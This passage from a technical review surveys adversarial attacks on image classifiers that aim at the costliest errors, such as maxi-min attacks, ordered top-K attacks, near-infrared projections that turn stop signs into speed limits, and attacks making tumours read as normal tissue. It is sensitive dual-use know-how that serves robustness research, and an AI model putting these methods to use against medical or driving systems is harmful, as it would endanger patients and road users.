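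As the probability of grade 2 approaches 1, J approaches 8 and the gradient toward grade 2 shrinks. J can then rise further only if probability shifts to grade 0 or 1, and both have very little. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied the same gradient with rewards in place of costs. In one run, three options had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The search first moved toward the second-best option and needed more than 7,000 steps to leave it. When they swapped the first two starting probabilities, the search was close to the best option after 100 steps.

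PGD under an ℓ∞ budget probably stalls less, because it moves each pixel by a full step however small the gradient is. But its early steps still follow the probable classes and can use up the budget before the attack turns toward grade 0. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax would help. With a constant of 2, the pull of grade 0 on the original photograph rises from 13% to 77% of the pull of grade 2.

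If all errors cost 1, J is $1 - p_y$. Its gradient is then the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, and since PGD uses only the gradient's sign, the attack takes the same steps as an untargeted cross-entropy attack. Unequal costs shift the attack towards higher-cost errors, but it keeps its bias towards the runner-up class.

### What the budget changes

J is a weighted average of the costs, so it can't exceed the highest cost, and it approaches that cost only when nearly all the probability is on the costliest class. An attacker with no budget limit therefore does best with a targeted attack on that class.

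With a small budget, a class with a lower misclassification cost can be the better target. Suppose the attacker can give a grade 3 eye a probability of at most 0.30 for grade 0, or at most 0.70 for grade 2, with the rest on the true grade. The expected cost J is 4.8 for grade 0 and 5.6 for grade 2. The attacker therefore targets grade 2 and causes an error that costs 8, whereas targeting grade 0 would have left the label correct.

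The same loss, J, can guide a search but doesn't measure the damage, because it can be high when the actual cost is 0. If grade 0 could reach a probability of 0.45, for example, J would be 7.2 and the attack would select that result, although the label would still be grade 3 and the cost 0.

### Raising the defender's lowest expected cost

Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, proposed an attack on defenders who already choose labels by minimum expected cost. It raises the lowest expected cost that any label offers:

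$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \min_k\; R(k \mid x + \delta)$$

Its creators believed the maxi-min attack was the first designed to maximize cost directly. The formula does not include the true class, so an attacker can use it without knowing that class. However, the attack only removes labels that appear low-cost according to the classifier's own probabilities, and does not target a label that is harmful for the particular image.

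Their example has three classes, and missing class 3 is the serious error:

| True class | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The expected costs of the three labels are $p_2 + 10p_3$, $p_1 + 10p_3$ and $3(p_1 + p_2)$. The lowest of them is greatest when all three equal 2.4, at probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A targeted attack that made the classifier label a class 3 image as class 1 would cause an error that costs 10. Hartnett and colleagues therefore expected maxi-min to do worse than costly targets wherever PGD can fully solve both problems.

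With five grades and absolute distance as the cost, the maxi-min optimum puts half of the probability on grade 0 and half on grade 4, so every label has an expected cost of 2. For a grade 3 eye, the actual cost can be anywhere from 0 to 3, depending on how the classifier breaks the tie.

### The ImageNet experiment

Hartnett and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive ones, with these costs for an error:

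| True class | Predicted ordinary | Predicted sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5 |
| Sensitive | 200 | 2 |

The experiment tested three attacks against a hardened network, ResNeXt-101, on all 50,000 validation images. Each attack took 10 steps with a budget of 16 brightness levels, twice the usual budget. One aimed at random classes, one at the classes with the highest cost, and the third was maxi-min. The table shows the results for a defender who picks the most probable class and for one who picks the class with the lowest expected cost.

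| Attack | Most probable: accuracy | Most probable: mean cost | Lowest cost: accuracy | Lowest cost: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random targets | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costliest targets | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | **13.94** | 49.2% | **3.50** |

These averages include images that the network misclassified before any attack. Against a defender that predicts the most probable class, maxi-min added 7.47 to the mean cost, while targeted attacks added about 2. Against the minimum-cost defender, maxi-min added 1.12 and targeted attacks added about 0.6.

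Maxi-min did this with fewer errors than the targeted attacks, so it must have caused different errors. A tenth of the images are sensitive, and only mistaking one of these for an ordinary class costs 200. The accuracy and mean cost together imply that this happened to 25–31% of the sensitive images without an attack, 32–40% with random targets, and 61–68% under maxi-min.

The cost matrix may explain this result. If the classifier spreads probability evenly within each of the two groups, which is the best case for maxi-min, the lowest expected cost peaks at 4.94, with only 2% of the probability on sensitive classes. To bring a sensitive image to that point, the attack must remove nearly all the probability from the image's group, which produces the costliest error. An ordinary image needs only a slight rise in the probability of the sensitive classes, and its most probable label can stay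 correct. Maxi-min therefore produced the costly errors without using the true class, but only because the optimum for this matrix happens to be where the classifier labels sensitive images as ordinary.

The same altered images also raised the mean cost on two other networks that the attacker had not used. When these networks predicted the most probable class, mean cost rose from 7.22 to 11.68 on one and from 7.73 to 12.03 on the other, a smaller rise than on the attacked network. When they made minimum-cost predictions, it rose by 0.98 and 1.08, nearly as much as the 1.12 on the attacked network.

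### Why costly targets gained so little

For a sensitive image, 900 of the 999 wrong classes have the maximum cost of 200, so a random target has that cost about 90% of the time. For an ordinary image, choosing the costliest target raises the cost only from 1 to 5.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) had also trained the networks against this kind of attack. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes adversarial training on targeted PGD with the same budget and 30 steps. The attacks of Hartnett and colleagues used only 10 steps. They lowered accuracy by only about 11 points, and a run that misses its target does not incur the target's cost.

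A rough calculation supports both explanations. If a 43% error rate were spread evenly across all images and all wrong classes, the mean cost would be about 8.3, close to the measured 8.45. If each of those errors had instead produced the most costly label for its image, the mean would be only about 10.6. Most of maxi-min's lead came from producing more errors on sensitive images.

Hartnett and colleagues varied the number of steps from 10 to 1,000. With 100 or 200 steps, many of the attacks became much stronger, and those aimed at costly targets then beat those aimed at random ones against both kinds of defender. Maxi-min stayed far ahead against defenders that predict the most probable class, but lost ground to the targeted attacks against defenders that make minimum-cost predictions. This fits the three-class example, in which a targeted attack has further to go but reaches a higher cost.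 Even with 10,000 images, the margins of error were wide, especially for the minimum-cost defender.

### Calibration

Minimum-cost predictions depend on the probabilities themselves, not just on which is highest. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that labels it gives a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Hartnett and colleagues measured the average gap between probability and accuracy on 5,000 unaltered images and found 0.055. Dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature, in this case 1.124, reduced the gap to 0.016. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order, so the most probable class stays the same.

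Calibration changes minimum-cost predictions. With the ImageNet costs, the defender switches to a sensitive label once the sensitive classes have roughly 2% to 2.5% of the probability, and the flatter probabilities after calibration reach that threshold more often. On unaltered images, calibration lowered the accuracy of these predictions from 61.2% to 57.5% but reduced their mean cost only from 2.38 to 2.35.

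Under attack, the extra caution reduced the cost of uncalibrated maxi-min from 3.50 to 3.38 but raised the cost of random targets from 2.94 to 3.21, presumably because more ordinary images received a sensitive label at a cost of 5. The attacker can also calibrate, by computing the attack's gradients with the same temperature. This raised maxi-min's cost from 3.50 to 4.16 against an uncalibrated defender, but only from 3.38 to 3.39 against a calibrated one.

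Hartnett and colleagues fitted the temperature on unaltered images, so "calibrated" does not mean that the probabilities were accurate under attack.

### Attacker and defender as a game

These choices form a zero-sum game between attacker and defender. The next table gives the mean cost for each pair of choices. Calibration does not affect a defender who picks the most probable class, so one row covers that defender with and without calibration. "Cal." marks an attacker who calibrates.

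| Defender | Random | Random, cal. | Costliest | Costliest, cal. | Maxi-min | Maxi-min, cal. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 13.94 | 13.97 |
| Lowest cost | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Lowest cost, calibrated | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.38 | **3.39** |

The value in bold marks a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Calibrated maxi-min has the highest cost in every row, so it is the attacker's best choice whatever the defender does. The defender has no choice that is best against every attack, because calibration helps against maxi-min but hurts against targeted attacks. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can still reduce the worst-case cost from 4.16 to 3.39 by calibrating.

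The equilibrium depends on small differences. Against the calibrated defender, the two versions of maxi-min differ by 0.01, with margins of error of 0.10 and 0.14. The game covers only 10-step attacks, and longer runs had already narrowed maxi-min's lead. It also leaves out the direct loss J, which uses the true class and might have beaten maxi-min.

The decision rule mattered much more than the attack. The minimum-cost defender had a mean cost of 4.16 under the strongest attack in the table, while a defender who picked the most probable class had a mean cost of 6.47 with no attack.

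### Attacking minimum-cost predictions

An attacker who wants a minimum-cost defender to choose a particular costly label has to give that label the lowest expected cost. Making it the most probable label may not be enough. After attack B, the classifier gives the grade 3 eye a probability of 0.554 of being grade 0. A defender who picks the most probable grade would call the eye healthy, at a cost of 16. But under the asymmetric matrix, the expected cost is 6.13 for grade 0 and 5.19 for grade 2, so the minimum-cost defender chooses grade 2, at a cost of 8.

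To get grade 0 from this defender, the attacker needs a different margin:

$$\min_{j \ne k} R(j \mid x') - R(k \mid x')$$

Apart from ties, this is positive exactly when the defender chooses k. If only grades 0 and 3 have any probability, grade 0 needs more than two thirds of it to be chosen, instead of more than half. Hartnett and colleagues' targeted attacks optimised only the target's probability, so they may understate what an attacker could do to this defender.

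Minimum-cost predictions also let an attacker cause a costly error without changing the most probable class. If a healthy eye has probabilities of 0.65 for grade 0 and 0.35 for grade 4, the most probable class is still correct. However, the expected cost is 7.0 for predicting grade 0 and 6.5 for predicting grade 4, so the minimum-cost defender chooses grade 4, an error that costs 10. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) showed that attackers can severely distort a model's confidence with few queries and without changing its predicted label. Existing defences and recalibration methods had significant limitations against these attacks. The study did not apply a cost matrix, but a defender who uses one would act on the distorted probabilities.

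### From random classes to ordered grades

Hartnett and colleagues shuffled the classes so that similar ones would not be grouped together. A sensitive class is therefore no more similar to other sensitive classes than to ordinary ones, and its closest competitor is usually ordinary. On a disease scale, the easiest error is usually a neighbouring grade, which has a low cost. In the asymmetric matrix of Dvora and colleagues, only one label, grade 0, has the top cost for a grade 4 eye, compared with 900 labels for a sensitive ImageNet class. On such a scale, choosing costly targets could well have a larger advantage over choosing random ones, and an attack that maximises J could be less effective if grade 0 is improbable.

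The experiment has no untargeted attack, so it can't show how much a severity-aware attack adds to one that accepts any error.

Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that the values in the matrix were largely arbitrary. They picked values for which minimum-cost predictions would differ from the most probable class but would not always be a sensitive class. With these costs, a program that gave every image the same sensitive label would have a mean cost of about 4.7, which is lower than that of the hardened network's most probable labels on unaltered images. Few users would want that program, so users would probably not accept a cost ratio of 200 to 5 in practice.

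Hartnett and colleagues used one cost matrix throughout, and they caution that their conclusions may change with another. A more careful evaluation would derive the costs from the task or test several matrices. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) assigns a severity of 0, 1 or 2 to every possible confusion in two collections of road signs. Misreading a speed limit of 50 as 60 has severity 1, and misreading it as 120 has severity 2.

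### Whether the attacker knows the costs

Both J and maxi-min need a cost matrix, and Hartnett and colleagues gave the attacker the defender's matrix. They left open whether an attacker could infer it from the classifier's predictions. With two classes, inferring the ratio of the two costs is simple if the attacker can see the probabilities as well as the labels, because the probability at which the label changes depends only on that ratio. With costs of 200 and 5, the classifier would assign the sensitive label once its probability reached 5/205, or 2.4%, and the attacker could calculate the ratio of 40 to 1 from that. With more classes, the attacker would have to find many such boundaries, and the task would be harder for an attacker who sees only labels.

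An attacker who wants profit doesn't need the defender's cost matrix. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, model fraudsters who subtract the expense of altering a transaction from the money they gain if it passes. They expect fraudsters to know these amounts, while the defender has to estimate them. The defender can safely underestimate the attacker's expenses, because a system that resists an attacker with low expenses also resists one with higher expenses.

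### Later attacks on expected values

Since 2019, researchers have used cost matrices mainly for defence. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the kind of guarantee that Hartnett and colleagues called for. Chen and colleagues generate a targeted attack toward every class and weight each attack by its cost, but they use the altered images only to train a classifier that makes fewer costly mistakes on ordinary images.

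The closest later attack, from *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), is more general. It moves any average computed from a model's predicted probabilities toward a value the attacker chooses. When the average is an expected cost and the model is a softmax classifier, the attack's gradient formula reduces to the one for J. The attack estimates the gradient from random samples for models whose averages have no exact formula.

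A test of the attack used data about 4,898 white wines, with 11 chemical measurements each and quality scores from 3 to 8. In the scenario, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency, and a wine's market value rises faster than its quality score. Accurate measurements give an expected profit of about 1.4, and the winery wants the agency's estimate to imply a profit of 3. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was enough to achieve this. A one-step attack needed a larger budget and was less stable.

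Limiting the attacker's knowledge of the model weakened the attack less than one might expect. An attacker who didn't know the network's design did almost as well as one who did. At a budget of 0.5, the typical distance from the target was 0.43 for an attacker who knew only the seven most informative measurements, 0.73 for one who had a third of the training data, and 1.36 for one who knew only the seven least informative measurements. In all these cases, the attacker, a winery, still knew exactly how much each quality score was worth to it.

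The wine scores are ordered, but the model treats quality as a continuous number. In another test on the same data, Arce and colleagues set the target at twice the average score, or nearly 12 on a scale whose highest score is 8. A classifier with fixed grades can't predict a grade above the top of its scale, and the cost changes only when the attacker moves the input across a decision boundary.

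## Attacks that set the order of the top predictions

Some classifiers show a ranked list of labels, and some programs read several labels before acting. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, noticed that a targeted attack can succeed and still leave the true label near the top of that list. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, on an ordinary ImageNet network. It succeeded on every image, but the true label stayed among the top three on 71.9% of the images and among the top five on 87.0%.

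In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker chooses K wrong labels $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and their order. The attack succeeds only if the K highest-scoring classes are exactly these labels in exactly this order:

$$z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > \dots > z_{t_K} > \max_{j \notin \{t_1, \dots, t_K\}} z_j$$

With K = 1, this is an ordinary targeted attack. With C classes, the chain consists of C − 1 inequalities, because the last label on the list must also score higher than every class not on the list.

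Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, give the example of a tool that rates cancer risk from medical images on seven levels: none, minimal, low, moderate, high, very high and extremely high. Suppose an attacker wants a "very high" case to come out with the least alarming levels first. The condition is

$$z_{\text{none}} > z_{\text{minimal}} > z_{\text{low}} > \max(z_{\text{moderate}}, z_{\text{high}}, z_{\text{very high}}, z_{\text{extreme}})$$

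which makes six inequalities, two within the list and four between "low" and the remaining levels.

### Adversarial distillation

Zhang and Wu's method first writes down the output the attacker wants and then searches for an image that produces it:

1. Give the first label on the list a logit of 10, the next 9.7, the next 9.4 and so on.
2. Give every other class a logit of at most about 1, which is higher the closer its name is in meaning to the names on the list.
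3. Turn these logits into probabilities with the softmax function.
4. Change the image in small gradient steps to bring the classifier's probabilities closer to the designed ones. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation.
5. Repeat the search with nine different weights for the two parts of the loss.

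For the risk tool, the designed probabilities are about 44% for "none", 32% for "minimal" and 24% for "low", with almost nothing left for the other four levels. The attacker needs only the right order, which probabilities of 60%, 30% and 5% would also give, but the loss would keep pushing those probabilities toward the designed values.

With 1,000 steps in each of the nine runs, the method succeeded on ResNet-50 for all random lists of five labels and 98.4% of random lists of ten. With 30 steps per run, it succeeded for 80.7% of the lists of five and 0.2% of the lists of ten. The method largely failed for lists of 20 or more.

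### QuadAttacK

QuadAttacK works with the inequalities themselves. It uses the fact that image classifiers usually end in a linear layer: the earlier layers turn the image into a vector of features $h$, and the last layer computes the logits as $z = Ah + b$. Each inequality compares two logits, so it is also linear in the features. If the matrix D has one row per inequality, with +1 for the logit that should be higher and −1 for the other, the whole chain is $Dz > 0$. Each round of the attack has three steps:

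1. Compute the features $h$ of the current image.
2. Find the closest feature vector $h^*$ that has the right order with a small margin:

$$\min_{h^*} \|h^* - h\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(Ah^* + b) \ge 0.2$$

3. Take one gradient step on the pixels that moves the image's features toward $h^*$, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

Step 2 is a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints, and standard software solves it reliably. Step 3 is harder because a small change in the features may need a large change in the pixels, and there may be no valid image with the features $h^*$.

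With 60 steps and lists of ten labels, QuadAttacK succeeded on 99.8% of attempts on ResNet-50, compared with 10.0% for adversarial distillation. With lists of 20, its success rate ranged from 25.5% on ResNet-50 to 91.8% on DenseNet-121, while adversarial distillation never succeeded. The perturbations do not transfer easily to other networks. QuadAttacK is also slower per step, running about 2.5 steps per second on ResNet-50, compared with 32 for adversarial distillation.

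### RisingAttacK

The newest of the three methods, RisingAttacK, solves for the pixels directly. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) named it after the right singular vectors it uses.

The idea is easiest to see with a single inequality. Suppose the logit for "none" is 4 below the logit for "very high", and the gradient of this gap with respect to the pixels has an ℓ2 norm of 8. If the gap changed linearly, the smallest perturbation that closed it would follow the gradient for a distance of 4/8 = 0.5. With many inequalities there are many such gradients, and the attacker needs the smallest perturbation that satisfies all the inequalities together. RisingAttacK looks for it as follows:

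1. Keep the logits of the K listed classes and of the 5K strongest other classes, and combine the rest into one smooth maximum. For K = 20, this leaves 121 numbers instead of 1,000.
2. Compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of these numbers changes with each pixel value, and subtract its rows to get the gradient of each gap.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the table of gap gradients. This yields a set of perpendicular directions in image space, the right singular vectors, and a singular value for each, which measures how strongly a move in that direction changes the gaps.
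4. Find the smallest combination of these directions that produces the right order, assuming that the logits change linearly.
5. Cap the most extreme 0.5% of the pixel changes, update the image and start again.

A move perpendicular to all the directions changes none of the gaps, so it would only make the perturbation larger. The quadratic program in step 4 can therefore solve for 120 unknowns for K = 20 instead of 150,528 pixel values. The attack switches between trying to reach the right order quickly from the current image and trying to get closer to the original image.

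The published derivation of step 4 is flawed because it multiplies both sides of the inequalities by a matrix that can have negative entries. This can reverse some of the inequalities, so the small problem is not strictly equivalent to the large one. The success rates do not depend on this derivation because they come from the networks' actual outputs.

### Success rates and perturbation sizes

Paniagua and colleagues compared the two newer methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, with five random lists for each K. The table shows results after 60 steps. "Change" is the largest change to any pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255, averaged over successful attacks.

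| Network | K | QuadAttacK: success | QuadAttacK: change | RisingAttacK: success | RisingAttacK: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 99.7% | 7.9 | 95.6% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 83.4% | 27.5 | 83.1% | 7.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 20.8% | 34.4 | 66.4% | 13.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5 | 100.0% | 6.7 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 83.4% | 32.3 | 98.1% | 11.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30 | 0.0% | – | 40.7% | 26.8 |
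| ViT-B | 5 | 99.8% | 7.3 | 57.1% | 3.3 |
| ViT-B | 20 | 78.3% | 20.8 | 98.6% | 9.2 |
| ViT-B | 30 | 32.7% | 26.3 | 95.3% | 22.3 |
| DeiT-B | 5 | 99.8% | 6.2 | 99.9% | 3.1 |
| DeiT-B | 20 | 96.1% | 18.7 | 99.6% | 7.2 |
| DeiT-B | 30 | 6.4% | 25.4 | 51.5% | 20.5 |

On ResNet-50 and DeiT-B, RisingAttacK could force a chosen list of top 20 labels, in order, with an average largest change below the usual limit of eight levels. It is clearly the stronger attack for long lists, but the choice is less obvious for short ones. With five labels on ViT-B, it succeeded on 57.1% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for QuadAttacK. Paniagua and colleagues still rate RisingAttacK 1.76 times better there, because their combined metric multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. Those sizes cover only successful attacks, so a method that fails on the harder images can appear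 to need smaller perturbations than it does.

Results from different papers are not comparable. QuadAttacK's success rate on ResNet-50 with 20 labels was 25.5% in 2023 and 83.4% in a 2025 test that used a differently trained version of the network.

A five-grade disease scale has only four wrong grades, so the results for short lists are the relevant ones. But none of these experiments used ordinal labels or an adversarially trained network. The attacks also minimize the size of the perturbation instead of keeping it within a fixed ε, so their success rates provide little information about robust accuracy.

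### Distant targets

Zhang and Wu also tested whether some lists are harder to produce than others. They attacked ResNet-50 with lists of five labels, chosen either by the network's scores for the original image or by how similar the class names are to the true one. With 1,000 steps per run, every attack succeeded, so the last column compares only perturbation size.

| Labels on the list | Success with 30 steps per run | ℓ2 norm with 1,000 steps per run |
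|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 99.9% | 0.65 |
| Lowest scores | 68.6% | 1.47 |
| Most similar names | 96.5% | 1.05 |
| Least similar names | 77.1% | 1.39 |

Distant labels were harder to reach, even with more computing time. The lowest-scored labels needed more than twice the perturbation of the highest-scored ones, so attacks on them would fail under a tight limit on perturbation size. Name similarity had a much smaller effect when the attack targeted a single label. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Wu (2019), *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, gives average norms of 0.46 for similar names and 0.49 for dissimilar ones.

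The 2025 paper seems to contradict this. It reports that the lowest-scored labels were no harder to reach than random ones, but its figures are mixed. For lists of 30 labels, switching from random to lowest-scored labels lowered RisingAttacK's success rate from 66.4% to 53.4% on ResNet-50 but raised it from 40.7% to 85.2% on DenseNet-121. For single labels, the lowest-scored ones needed perturbations with a 9% to 21% larger ℓ2 norm than random ones on all four networks.

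The two findings are compatible because random ImageNet labels are mostly distant too. Zhang and Wu's comparison of near and distant labels is more relevant to a disease scale.

### When the order does harm

The definition does not include costs, and most of the lists in these experiments were random. A successful attack therefore shows that the attacker can control the list. This control is harmful only if the order follows the costs and the reader uses more than the first label.

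The next table applies the penalties of Dvora and colleagues, extended to seven levels, to a patient at very high risk. It assumes three ways of using the predictions: a program acts on the top label, a program weights the penalties of the top three labels by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or a cautious doctor acts on the most alarming of those three labels.

| First three labels | First label only | Weighted | Most alarming |
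|---|---|---|---|
| None, minimal, low | 24 | 22.0 | 16 |
| Low, minimal, none | 16 | 18.0 | 16 |
| Moderate, low, minimal | 12 | 14.0 | 12 |
| Extremely high, high, moderate | 4 | 6.0 | 4 |
| None, very high, minimal | 24 | 16.4 | 0 |

An ordinary targeted attack on "none" could produce the list in the last row, with the true level still second. If the program acts only on the first label, this attack does as much damage as one that produces "none, minimal, low". It is also at least as easy, because any image that satisfies the full chain of inequalities also has "none" first. The attacker therefore gains nothing from controlling the rest of the list and can try single targets in order of the damage they would do.

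The cautious doctor would catch the ordinary attack but not the ordered one. Even here, the order within the list doesn't matter, since "none, minimal, low" and "low, minimal, none" both cost 16. The attacker only has to fill the top three places with harmless-looking levels. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) describes such an unordered attack for black-box attackers who can read the classifier's scores. After 40,000 queries, its targeted version succeeded on 87.7% of images with two labels and 53.5% with four.

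Only the weighted program makes the order itself matter, and the attacker then does best to put the costliest label first.

As with attack B, putting a label first may not be enough against a defender who predicts the label with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an attack gives "none", "minimal" and "low" probabilities of 0.160, 0.150 and 0.145, and each of the other levels about 0.136. This is the order the attacker wanted, but "high" has the lowest expected cost, so the defender predicts "high" and the error costs 8 instead of 24. Such narrow gaps are realistic, because Paniagua and colleagues report that QuadAttacK often leaves little margin between the listed labels when those labels are far from the original predictions.

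### Does a plausible list hide the attack?

The QuadAttacK paper argues that ordered attacks are harder to notice. In its example, the attacker makes the classifier rank the top predictions for the "very high" case as "moderate, low, minimal", which lowers the urgency but is still a logical sequence. A list such as "low, very high, minimal" could raise suspicion.

For ordinal labels, one reasonable test of plausibility is whether the probabilities fall off on both sides of a single peak. "None, very high, minimal" fails this test. So does attack B on the grade 3 photograph, where grade 0 comes first and grades 2 and 3 tie for second, ahead of grade 1. But the costliest list, "none, minimal, low", passes, since a classifier could well produce the same list for a patient with no risk.

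A doctor may have other reasons for doubt, such as an earlier scan that showed very high risk. "Moderate" might then attract less attention than "none", but it would also reduce the asymmetric penalty for the error from 24 to 12.

Zhang and Wu's finding that the true label often stays near the top gives the argument some indirect support, but the finding depends on the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack left the true label at an average rank of 2.6, while untargeted PGD, which used much larger perturbations, pushed it down to 306.5. An attacker can therefore push the true label off a short list without setting the order of the top predictions.

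In the papers on these three methods, the researchers measured success, perturbation size and speed, but did not run a detector or show the lists to people to test whether plausible ones escape notice. Most of the lists were implausible. One, for a photograph of a wading bird, begins with "mask, analog clock, slide rule, Siberian husky".

Paniagua and colleagues also claim that RisingAttacK evades simple detectors that check whether the top label has changed. This contradicts their definition. They attack only correctly classified images and never put the true label on the list, so every success changes the top label.

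Controlling more labels also takes a larger perturbation, which might make the image easier to detect. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ2 norm of RisingAttacK's perturbations rose from 0.61 for one label to 1.15 for five and 3.75 for twenty. A fair test would give an ordered attack and an ordinary targeted attack the same first label and the same perturbation limit, then compare how often doctors or detectors flag each.

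### Search rankings are a different target

Attacks on search engines also involve a "top K", but they reorder items instead of classes. *RobustMask* (2025) defends against attackers who manipulate text to lift a document into the top K results. A search engine ranks separate documents, each with its own score, whereas an ordered top-K attack changes the ranking of possible labels for a single image, which produces all the scores. A guarantee that no lower-ranked document can enter the top K therefore does not protect a classifier that grades disease severity.

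The RisingAttacK paper blurs this distinction by naming search engines and medical triage as systems at risk. A triage queue ranks patients, so an attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment has to lower that patient's risk rating. The order of the remaining labels matters only if the hospital's software uses those labels to calculate the patient's place in the queue.

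## Tests on disease images and speed-limit signs

Most of the experiments so far used everyday photographs, with costs that the researchers invented or took from a tree of categories. Errors on road signs and medical images have more obvious consequences, since a car might drive past a stop sign or a surgeon might leave a tumour in place. Several teams have attacked road-sign and medical-image classifiers, but none gave the attack a cost matrix. Instead, they considered severity when choosing targets or counting successes, or mentioned it only in the discussion.

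### Speed limits and stop signs

Many car cameras pick up near-infrared light, which people can't see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used it to project patterns onto road signs, so that a classifier read a different sign while a human driver would notice nothing. Their attacker sees only the classifier's probabilities. They defined three dangerous changes:

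- **Brake:** any other speed limit becomes the lowest one.
- **Accelerate:** any other speed limit becomes the highest one.
- **Ignore stop:** a stop sign becomes a speed limit.

They first simulated the attack on German signs with limits from 20 to 120 km/h, using 150 images of each sign, and on American signs with limits from 25 to 45 mph. The table shows the results in the dimmest light they simulated, where the attack works best. "Queries" is the average number of times the attacker consulted the classifier.

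| Change | German: success | German: queries | American: success | American: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 96.1% | 128 | 100% | 16 |
| Accelerate | 99.9% | 28 | 100% | 31 |
| Ignore stop | 76.4% | 376 | 98.5% | 91 |
| Any sign to any other sign | 95.1% | 68 | 98.0% | 72 |

The last row shows an untargeted attack, which was tested on all 43 types of German sign, while the acceleration test used only speed limits. The untargeted attack succeeded less often than the attack targeting the highest speed limit. That would be impossible on the same images, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Since the tests covered different signs, the table does not show how many successes an attacker gives up by insisting on a dangerous label.

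Brighter surroundings weaken the projected pattern and widen the differences between the attack's success rates. At 4,000 lux, the attack on German signs produced a wrong label 67.9% of the time, but it produced the lowest speed limit only 41.1% of the time and turned stop signs into speed limits 15.1% of the time.

Zimmer and colleagues think stop signs were hardest because they look so different from speed-limit signs. Their other tests suggest this is not the whole explanation, since turning a priority-road sign into a yield, roadworks or speed-limit sign succeeded up to 98% of the time, although those signs also look very different from it. The 76.4% success rate for stop signs also understates the danger. It fits 917 successes in 1,200 attempts, or 150 stop signs with eight target limits each. An attacker who would accept any speed limit could try all eight on every sign and would probably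 succeed more often.

Speed limits are ordinal labels, so these results can also show whether distant labels are harder to reach. At 2,000 lux, the attack turned each German limit into 20 km/h at the following rates:

| Original limit | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Success | 99.3% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 88.7% | 95.3% |

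The distance between the true label and the target label had no consistent effect on how often the attack succeeded. For example, the attack turned 120 into 20 more often than it turned 60 into 20. In the one-score grader, the farthest label in a given direction always needs the largest budget. A sign classifier, however, has a separate output for each sign and responds to the shape of the digits rather than the size of the number. Disease grades may behave differently because neighbouring grades share many of the same lesions.

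In this study, severity affects only the choice of target. Reading 100 as 120 and reading 20 as 120 each count as one success in the acceleration test, although the second error is far more dangerous.

The team also tested real signs, with one sign change of each type and ten patterns per change. Indoors, every pattern worked. In a car park, nine braking patterns, eight acceleration patterns and all ten stop-sign patterns worked. Ten patterns are too few to rank the three changes. In video from a car passing at 30 km/h, the classifier output the intended wrong sign in 98.0% of frames for the braking change, 90.0% for acceleration and 84.5% for the stop sign. The tests used the researchers' own classifier, not a carmaker's driving system, so they don't show how a car would have reacted.

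### From tumour to "normal"

A hyperspectral image records many wavelengths of light at each point and can reveal differences between tissues that an ordinary photograph misses. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral Spatial Dependencies*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that assign a tissue type to each point of such an image. Their attack aims to make the classifiers label tumours as normal tissue. They chose this target because they consider it the most harmful error for patients, and for the same reason their main measure of success is accuracy on tumour tissue alone.

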